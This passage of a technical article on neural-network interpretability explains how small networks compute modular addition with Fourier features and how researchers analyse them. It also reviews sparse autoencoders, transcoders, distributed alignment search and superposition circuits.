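$$v_x=c_0+\sum_{k=1}^{56}\left(c_k\cos\frac{2\pi kx}{113}+s_k\sin\frac{2\pi kx}{113}\right).$$

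There are 113 coefficients for 113 numbers, so this is only a change of basis. Random weights would contain all 56 frequencies. In the trained embedding, Nanda and colleagues found only six frequencies with non-negligible coefficients, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The same five frequencies appear in the matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 scores. This matrix consists almost entirely of cosines and sines at these frequencies, with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size. The scores therefore depend almost entirely on ten directions in the hidden layer, two for each frequency. The ReLU, which blocks most changes of basis, doesn't interfere with this one because the Fourier transform acts on the input numbers and the answers and leaves the neurons unchanged.

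### How waves add numbers

Choose one frequency $k$ and let $w=2\pi k/p$. The embedding turns the number $a$ into the point $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$, which lies on a circle at the angle $wa$. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, and school trigonometry gives the rule:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

The score for a candidate answer $c$ is

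$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc.$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ or differs from it by a multiple of $p$, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The network therefore doesn't have to compute the remainder separately. The last step is also easy for a network, since $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ can be fixed outgoing weights.

Take $5+4$ modulo 7 with $k=1$, so that each step is $360°/7\approx 51.4°$. The number 5 lies at 257.1° and has coordinates $(-0.223,-0.975)$. The number 4 lies at 205.7° and has coordinates $(-0.901,-0.434)$. The rule gives

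$$\cos w(a+b)=0.201-0.423=-0.223,\qquad \sin w(a+b)=0.878+0.097=0.975.$$

That is the point at 102.9°, or two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2. The scores show why a network would use more than one frequency:

| Frequencies added together | Score for 2 | For 1 and 3 | For 0 and 4 | For 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
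| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With $p=113$, a single frequency separates the candidate answers poorly. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies clearly separates it from the right answer.

### Removing frequencies instead of neurons

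Nanda and colleagues checked that the network works this way. If it does, the hidden layer's activity along each of the ten directions should be a multiple of $\cos w(a+b)$ or $\sin w(a+b)$. These formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the variance along each direction. A weighted sum of the five terms $\cos w(a+b-c)$ explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

They then ran ablations, but on frequencies and directions instead of neurons. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, and removing any other frequency did no harm. Larger ablations gave these results:

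| What they kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| The whole network | 0.00000024 |
| Only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 0.00000012 |
| Everything in the hidden layer except the ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. The improvements in the middle rows are less important because the loss was already close to zero. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four key frequencies, which differed between networks. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

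The frequencies also explained why the network's performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly during training. Nanda and colleagues restricted earlier versions of the network to its final five frequencies and found that the loss began to fall well before this improvement. The mechanism had been forming gradually, and performance jumped when training removed the memorised answers that were obscuring it.

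These tests show what goes into the hidden layer and what comes out, but not how its 512 ReLUs turn one into the other.

### Clock and pizza

The rule for adding angles requires multiplying a wave in $a$ by a wave in $b$. A ReLU can't multiply its inputs directly, but an attention head can, because it multiplies the information it moves by a weight that depends on the input. In Nanda and colleagues' network, two of the four heads approximately compute such products.

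Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what happens if attention is fixed, so that it can only average the two inputs. Their networks, with $p=59$, still learned the task. They called the original method the clock and the new one the pizza. The pizza starts from the midpoint between the two points on the circle, whose first coordinate is

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa+\cos wb)=\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}.$$

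The second coordinate has the same form, with a sine in the last factor. The midpoint therefore lies at half the required angle (or directly opposite, if the first factor is negative), and the hidden layer has to double that angle. Pizza scores are $|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}|\cos w(a+b-c)$, whereas clock scores lack the first factor. That factor is a weakness when the two inputs lie opposite each other, as 1 and 7 do on an ordinary clock face, and 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

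Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with fixed attention. With only one circle left, the network was right on 32.8% of the pairs and failed completely at certain values of $a-b$. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also trained networks with different mixes of fixed and trainable attention, and these switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention became more trainable.

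Neither account covers everything these networks learn. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments arranged the numbers in clean circles, although all solved the task. Some arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later study.

### A population of neurons that computes an integral

Zhong and colleagues ran the hidden layer on every input and looked at the output to find out how it doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, wanted to derive this from the weights. They studied a network with fixed attention, $p=59$ and 512 neurons, and sorted the neurons by their main frequency. Neurons with the same frequency differ in phase, which is how far their wave is shifted. Neuron $i$, with phase $\phi_i$, has an activity proportional to $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi_i)]$.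 Its outgoing weight to answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(wc+2\phi_i)$, where the phase is almost exactly twice the neuron's own.

The phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c),$$

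which is the required score. To see why, let $\theta=\phi+\frac{w(a+b)}{2}$ and $\delta=w(a+b-c)$. The second factor becomes $\cos(2\theta-\delta)=\cos2\theta\cos\delta+\sin2\theta\sin\delta$. The sine part cancels between positive and negative $\theta$, and the ReLU is zero outside $-\frac{\pi}{2}<\theta<\frac{\pi}{2}$. What remains is $\cos\delta\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos2\theta\,d\theta=\frac23\cos\delta$.

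Five neurons are enough to show how this works. Give them the phases 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and let them compute $5+4$ modulo 7 at frequency 1. Leaving out a factor of 0.90 that applies to all of them, their activities are:

| Phase of neuron | Activity | Answer whose score it raises most |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | none |
| 72° | 0.55 | 4 |
| 144° | 0.96 | 1 |
| 216° | 0.04 | 6 |
| 288° | 0 | none |

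Each of the three active neurons gives its highest score to a wrong answer, but the total score is highest for 2, the right answer. The totals for the answers 0 to 6 are −0.13, 0.35, **0.57**, 0.36, −0.12, −0.51 and −0.51. Without the neuron at 72° the network would answer 1, and without the one at 144° it would answer 4. The trained network has over a hundred neurons at a typical frequency, so losing one should matter much less. As with the 100 equal neurons, a search for the smallest sufficient set would return an arbitrary selection of sample points, while the integral describes all of them in one line.

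The integral also makes it possible to limit the error without running the network on all 3,481 pairs. Each neuron's weight sets the width of its rectangle, and its phase sets where the network samples the curve. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the curve can't move far from the sampled height within a narrow rectangle. Adding up the worst cases, plus an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly doubled, gives a bound that holds for all $a$, $b$ and $c$. The number of steps grows only with the number of neurons plus the number of answers. Yip and colleagues report these errors as a fraction of the integral's average size:

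| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed upper bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A bound of 1 would be worthless, because assuming the output is always zero already achieves it. The measured errors are strong evidence for the integral, but the guaranteed bounds are weak, at about 10 to 16 times the measured errors. A ReLU is the sum of $x/2$ and $|x|/2$, and the bounds in the table cover only the second part, which does the doubling. For the whole ReLU, the bound at frequency 12 is worse than assuming zero, and the other three are only slightly better. Yip and colleagues left a bound on the network's final scores to future work.

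They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron (apart from any dominated by a constant term) had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights. These networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and all the measured errors were below 0.1 for 82% of those frequencies. The integral therefore describes most of these networks but not all.

### How specialised the neurons are

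Neurons in modular addition networks are often specialised by frequency, so these networks are only partly a case of unspecialised neurons. In Nanda and colleagues' network, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affected the scores almost exclusively through waves of that frequency. The hidden layer thus divides into groups, each of which could reasonably count as a circuit. Within a group, however, neurons differ only in phase, and the doubled angle exists only in the sum.

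More recent work finds the same arrangement in simpler networks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention, using $p=23$. Every neuron had a single frequency, each output phase was double the input phase, and the phases within a group were spread evenly. They describe the result as a majority vote in which the neurons' individual errors cancel. They also explain that each neuron starts with several frequencies, and the one that comes to dominate during training tends to be the one that starts out largest with its phases best aligned. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single-frequency neurons for a generalised version of the task. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the Fourier method in a recurrent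 network and confirmed it by intervening on the weights.

Neurons don't always specialise in this way. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) constructs cases in which training a single neuron on the task does not lead to a single frequency, and shows that the failure persists under several natural training procedures. A network could therefore have Fourier structure while its neurons mixed frequencies. The neurons could then not be grouped by frequency, and the analysis would be much harder to do by hand.

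### Is there really more than one algorithm?

Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the scores of their supposed pizza network, while the pizza formula explained 86%. The cause was a second, weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency, which helps where the pizza method is weak. When they looked only at the contribution of $|x|/2$, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%. A network's scores therefore don't reliably show which method it uses.

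McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all follow the same plan. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several of its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus can't be factored this way, so each frequency instead narrows the answer down to a set of neighbours on its own circle. With a modulus of 113 and a frequency of 42, the numbers 0, 35 and 70 are neighbours. The right answer is the one that every frequency's set contains. If the frequencies are chosen at random, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and the trained networks matched this prediction.

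In a second paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons of one frequency together, across hundreds of trained networks. In both clocks and pizzas, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the filled disc expected from the pizza method. This held even for a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, where two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance. If attention were doing much multiplication, the products should have appeared as extra dimensions. They go further than the first paper, concluding that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

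Their evidence is good for the networks they tested, and it suggests that the clock is a variant of the pizza. But it depends on each neuron having one clear frequency, and it concerns the neurons' inputs, whereas Zhong and colleagues based their distinction on the scores and their gradients. The accounts agree on the main points: the network uses a few frequencies, its neurons have different phases, and the answer emerges only when the neurons' contributions are summed.

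### Why this network could be explained

The researchers knew what the network was supposed to compute, and they could check any proposed formula on every possible input. The task's symmetry also made the Fourier basis the natural one to try. Adding 1 to either input moves the answer one step round the circle of numbers modulo the prime, and in the Fourier basis this shift rotates each frequency's circle without mixing the frequencies.

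Few other tasks have a suitable transform that is known in advance. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms elegant but specific to modular addition, and proposes a generalisation to other groups, which are sets with an operation similar to addition. However, McCracken and colleagues report that later work found a different mechanism for permutations. Even within modular arithmetic, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some operations have no known formula to look for. Yip and colleagues describe their own method as highly labour-intensive and say it needs automated tools to be practical. If nobody knows a suitable transform, the directions have to be learned from the network's activity.

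## Learned bases: sparse dictionaries and causal alignment

Researchers have two main ways to learn useful directions when nobody knows a suitable transform. They can train a sparse autoencoder to describe a layer's activity using as few directions as possible at a time. Or they can start from a guess about the network's algorithm and use distributed alignment search to look for the directions that hold the algorithm's intermediate results.

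### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to copy the activity of one layer of the network they are studying. If that activity is $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, the SAE computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W^{\text{dec}}z+b^{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ belongs to one dictionary feature. The matching column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, usually scaled to length 1, is the feature's direction in the layer, and the entry itself measures how active the feature is on this input. A dictionary typically has 16 to 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, on the assumption that the layer holds many features in superposition. Training minimises the average of

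$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit, such as 32 active features per input.

To describe a feature, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) mentions features for DNA sequences and legal terminology from early work on small transformers. But the loss depends only on the activity of one layer and, as *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out, not on how the network produced that activity or how later layers use it.

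### Circuits made of dictionary features

Dictionary features can replace neurons as the nodes of a circuit. Researchers can score each SAE feature much as attribution patching scores an edge, then keep the highest-scoring ones. The connections between these features are harder to describe, because they still pass through the network's original neurons.

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating a whole MLP block. It has the same form as an SAE, but it receives the block's input and learns to produce the block's output. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains, each feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the output. Because blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, feature $i$ in one block contributes

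$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

to the sum that determines feature $j$ in a later block, apart from any rescaling in between. If $z_i$ is 2 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 1. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. Paths through attention heads also depend on where the heads attend on that input.

Transcoders may also find better features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares them with SAEs on a network built so that the true features are known. The SAE could have learned the true output directions, but the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest match in the dictionary stayed between 0.365 and 0.469, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder did better on every measure in every configuration. A plausible reason is that it has to fit how inputs become outputs, so fewer wrong dictionaries work as well as the true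 one.

Both methods leave an error, $x-\hat x$, which is the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Researchers often add this error to the circuit as an extra node, which restores the network's behaviour but leaves part of the computation unexplained. Even a small error can matter, because the loss weights directions by how much they vary, regardless of how strongly the output depends on them.

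A transcoder circuit is a circuit of the substitute network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a circuit explains the original network only if the substitute is faithful, and that matching outputs don't establish faithfulness. Changing a feature and measuring the effect on the original network's output is a better test. However, it shows only that the feature's direction matters, and the original network may compute that direction differently from the substitute.

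### When the computation uses many directions at once

The three-neuron copier from the first section shows how the sparsity penalty applies to a dense computation. Apart from a constant, its hidden activity is $a(1,2,2)+b(2,1,-2)+c(2,-2,1)$, so the right dictionary has three directions, one for each input. The table gives the total feature activity that different dictionaries need to reproduce the hidden activity exactly on two inputs. The penalty is $\lambda$ times this total.

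| Directions in the dictionary | Only $a$ is 1 | $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The three input directions | 3 | 9 |
| The three neurons | 5 | 7 |
| One direction reserved for this combination | 3 | 5.2 |

The right dictionary has a lower penalty than the neurons when the inputs come one at a time. When they come together, it has the highest penalty in the table, and a dictionary that reserves a direction for the combination has the lowest. For any set of directions, reserving one for the combination never gives a higher penalty than using the separate directions, because the length of a sum of vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths.

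Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are always 0 or 1. A dictionary with seven features, one for each combination except all zeros, can then reproduce every input exactly with at most one active feature. But this dictionary is a lookup table, and it doesn't show that the network copies three independent quantities. With 16 such variables, the table would need 65,535 entries, and a smaller dictionary would need more than one active feature for some inputs or would reproduce them with some error.

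Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured the effect of this mismatch on artificial data. They trained SAEs on mixtures of a few active features and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. At the same accuracy, the SAEs' descriptions of the noise were much less sparse. So if an SAE reconstructs a dense layer poorly, or needs many features per input, the layer may have no sparse description.

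The outputs of a layer of 16 ReLU neurons are never negative, so the neurons already form a dictionary of 16 features with no reconstruction error. A learned dictionary is only useful if it is sparser or easier to understand than the neurons. A dictionary with 32 times as many features as neurons would have 512 features and over 16,000 weights, whereas ARC's entire 16-neuron network has 432 weights.

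Chance matches are also more likely in so few dimensions. Among 512 random directions in a 16-dimensional space, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.68. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.34. A similarity that would be strong evidence of a match in a language model could therefore arise by chance in a small layer. A dictionary with only 16 features avoids some of these chance matches, but it amounts to a change of basis in which the sparsity penalty chooses the axes. That choice is reliable only if one or a few of the network's variables are usually active at a time.

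### Plausible features from random networks

Heap and colleagues also tested whether the usual evaluations could distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. They scored each feature by having a language model describe it from texts that activated it, then having a language model use the description to judge where the feature was active.

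In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smaller models. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word. The random networks probably scored well because text itself is sparse. Any particular word is rare, and a random network still turns different words into different activity, so an SAE can find a feature for a word even if the network has learned nothing.

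Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find only such features, because they found that training clearly changed how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. This suggests that trained networks have more abstract features, although a feature that responds to many words isn't necessarily abstract.

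Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common. The fourth type, which strictly limits the number of active features per input, recovered 43%. When the features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, while the others still recovered almost none.

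They then trained SAEs on language models while keeping each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better in a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Such similar scores are a serious problem for the tests, but the directions weren't entirely random, since they could move up to 37° from where they started. SAEs with fixed random directions did worse, scoring about 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test and explaining 58% of the variance instead of 85%.

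Both sets of experiments suggest repeating the analysis as a control, once with random weights in the network and once with a random dictionary, and counting only the improvement over both as evidence. Shi and colleagues note that the network may not use a feature even if the feature's description is accurate, so claims about its role require an intervention.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to test hypotheses about the algorithm a network implements when the algorithm's variables may be spread over many neurons. DAS relies on the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, copies part of the hidden activity from the source run into the base run, and finishes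 the base run. The researcher then makes the matching swap of a variable in the algorithm. If the copied activity holds that variable, the network and the algorithm should give the same answer.

Earlier methods swapped whole neurons, whereas DAS swaps a subspace. It applies a rotation $R$ to the hidden activity, swaps some of the new coordinates and rotates back:

$$h'=R^{-1}\left(P_0Rh_{\text{base}}+P_1Rh_{\text{source}}\right).$$

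Here $P_1$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and $P_0$ keeps the others.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a two-neuron network for AND, which should answer "true" only if both inputs are 1. It computes

$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\quad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2,\quad \text{score}=h_1+h_2-1.8,$$

and answers "true" if the score is positive. The proposed algorithm stores the two inputs separately and then combines them. Take $(0,1)$ as the base and $(1,1)$ as the source, and swap the first stored value. The algorithm now has a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so its answer is "true".

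In the network, both neurons mix the two inputs. Rotating the activity by 20° undoes this, because $y_1=0.94h_1+0.34h_2$ equals $x_1$ and $y_2=-0.34h_1+0.94h_2$ equals $x_2$. The results of the two possible swaps are:

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base $(0,1)$ | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source $(1,1)$ | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with $h_1$ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
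| Base with $y_1$ from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Only the swap in rotated coordinates agrees with the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that agree. Over all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, swapping $y_1$ has an accuracy of 100%. Swapping $h_1$ fails only for the pair in the table, so its accuracy is still 94%. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the variable has been located correctly.

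For a real network the rotation $R$ is unknown, so DAS learns it by gradient descent. Training adjusts only $R$, not the network's weights, to bring the network's answers after each swap closer to the algorithm's. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns the number of coordinates too.

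### A 16-neuron test

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on networks with three hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons each. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results.

In the first hidden layer, DAS found a rotation with an accuracy of 1.00, where guessing gives about 0.50. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. Both figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training data, but the gap is large. The result shows that a 16-neuron layer can hold two simple variables that the search could not isolate in any group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the subspace for the first pair stored the objects themselves. They could not isolate the first object with a second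 rotation, so the subspace seems to hold the result of the comparison.

The same check gave a different result in BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One subspace perfectly matched a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word. The layer was storing the two words, which later layers could still compare, and the perfect match on the original hypothesis had not shown this.

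DAS is also limited as a way to recover circuits because it finds where a variable is but not how the ReLUs compute it. In the 16-neuron network, accuracy fell to 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third, so the rotation didn't locate the variables in every layer. DAS also requires somebody to propose the right algorithm first, which is difficult when nobody understands how the network works.

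### Aligning any network with any algorithm

A rotation is a restricted kind of map, and the restriction turns out to be essential. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, a network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Each hidden layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
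- Each hidden layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because a sufficiently complicated invertible map can recover the input from the hidden state, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and map to a hidden state that produces that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

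Sutter and colleagues showed that trained maps can do something similar in practice. On the matching-pairs task, a nonlinear map reached over 80% accuracy on a 16-neuron network with random weights. In trained networks, nonlinear maps also removed the decline in later layers that Geiger and colleagues had found. On the indirect-object task, nonlinear maps perfectly aligned a simple algorithm with randomly initialised Pythia models, even though those models can't do the task.

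A trained map can still fail to fit. The theorem doesn't cover whether a map learned from some inputs works on others. For an algorithm that stores the first object, the nonlinear maps stayed at about 50%, apparently because they weren't powerful enough. Even so, a high score from a flexible map is weak evidence.

Linear maps are much less likely to produce false alignments. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks and found that accuracy rose above chance only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after training. For a small dense network, a good result from a rotation is therefore reasonably convincing if it also holds on unseen inputs, beats the results for rival algorithms and disappears when the weights are random.

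Allowing only linear maps could still miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a language model storing an algorithm's variables this way, but describes small recurrent networks that do so after being trained to repeat sequences. If a rotation fails on such a network, the proposed algorithm may be wrong, or the network may store the variables in a form that no rotation can separate. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They point to older debates about training classifiers to read information from hidden activity, in which researchers proposed measuring how much a classifier could memorise and penalising it for the length of its description.

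### Are neurons already a sparse basis?

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be no larger than circuits of SAE features. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to control its behaviour on this task, and about 200 reproduced it almost perfectly. The result challenges one reason dictionary methods became popular, which was that researchers thought neuron circuits would be too large.

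Two changes from earlier work account for the result. Earlier comparisons used the outputs of each MLP block, after a matrix has mixed the neurons' activations together. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with a method that treats each nonlinear step as linear around the current input, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, because the activations don't have to be approximated.

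They traced a second circuit, for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of its 257 neurons, they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

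This is good evidence against assuming that language models need a learned dictionary, but weaker evidence that most of their neurons are dispensable. The verb test measures only the difference between singular and plural sentences, and it uses mean ablation, which makes a neuron look unnecessary if it contributes equally to every sentence. Different tasks may also use different neurons, so every neuron could matter for something.

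The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges, or about 100 per neuron, to reproduce just over 80% of the behaviour. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group them.

Full density may be mainly a property of small or compressed networks, which have few neurons to spare. ACDC's circuits for copying kept a much larger share of the edges in the smallest Pythia model than in the largest, which fits this idea. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs also encourage sparsity, especially mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their MLP blocks. But they tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so their results don't show how density changes as a network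 shrinks. A cleaner test would be to train networks of different widths on the same task and remove neurons in groups.

A circuit can be a small share of a large network and still contain many neurons. Llama uses 100 to 200 neurons to choose a verb form, many times more than the 16 in a layer of the matching-pairs network. A tiny network trained on one task, with no idle neurons left, may be more like a circuit inside a large model than like the whole model. If so, explaining the circuits inside large models would also require methods for small dense networks.

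## Neuron classes and codewords: small networks that compute more functions than they have neurons

A layer can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons if only a few of the functions matter for any one input, because the functions can then share neurons. This is called computation in superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed that neural networks do this and illustrated it with a small network that outputs the absolute values of its inputs, a task that needs the ReLUs. A layer that computes this way cannot give each function its own neuron, so it is a good place to look for computations without specialised neurons. Researchers have worked out much of how two small networks of this kind work.

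### The AND of every pair

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on a task called Universal-AND, which Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) had introduced in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. The input is a list of 100 numbers, $v_1,\dots,v_{100}$, of which three are 1 and the rest are 0. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs, the network should output 1 if both numbers are 1, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can handle one pair, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1+v_2-1)$ is 1 only when both inputs are 1, but covering every pair this way takes 4,950 neurons. Newgas's standard network has 1,000:

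$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wv+b),\qquad z=Ry+c.$$

The second step, the readout, is linear, so the 1,000 ReLUs have to supply the nonlinearity for all 4,950 outputs.

On any input, three pairs have both numbers on, 291 have one on and 4,656 have neither. A network could therefore be right about almost every pair by always answering 0. Newgas prevented this by weighting the errors so that the three cases counted equally. Newgas also used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

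The trained network solves the task with some error, and every neuron contributes to every output. Training spread each AND over the whole layer even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, so a shortage of neurons does not fully explain the spreading.

### Four classes of neuron

The explanation starts from the observation that each neuron's 100 incoming weights take only two values, which are roughly the same for all neurons. Typically, a weight is 0.1 with probability 0.75 and −0.25 with probability 0.25. Which inputs get which value looks random.

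Now choose any two inputs, say $v_1$ and $v_2$. Each neuron has one of two weights on each, so the pair sorts the layer into four classes:

- *Class A* has the high weight on both inputs and contains $0.75^2$, or 56%, of the neurons.
- *Class B1* has the high weight on $v_1$ and the low weight on $v_2$, and contains 19%.
- *Class B2* has the reverse, and also contains 19%.
- *Class C* has the low weight on both and contains $0.25^2$, or 6%.

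Ignore the other 98 inputs for the moment and give every neuron a bias of 0.05. If both inputs are 1, the sum in a class A neuron is $0.1+0.1+0.05=0.25$. In class B1 or B2 it is $0.1-0.25+0.05=-0.1$, and in class C it is $-0.45$, so the ReLU turns these neurons off. The activities in all four cases are:

| Class | Neither input on | Only $v_1$ on | Only $v_2$ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
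| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $4(A+C-B1-B2)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs, and it depends entirely on the ReLU. Without the ReLU, $A+C$ would always equal $B1+B2$, because each sum contains one high and one low weight on each input. Any difference between the two sums therefore comes from the ReLU's nonlinearity, and here they differ only when both inputs are on.

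The trained readout follows this formula closely, with positive weights on classes A and C and negative weights on B1 and B2. Each neuron in class C gets more weight than each neuron in class A because class C has fewer neurons to make up its total.

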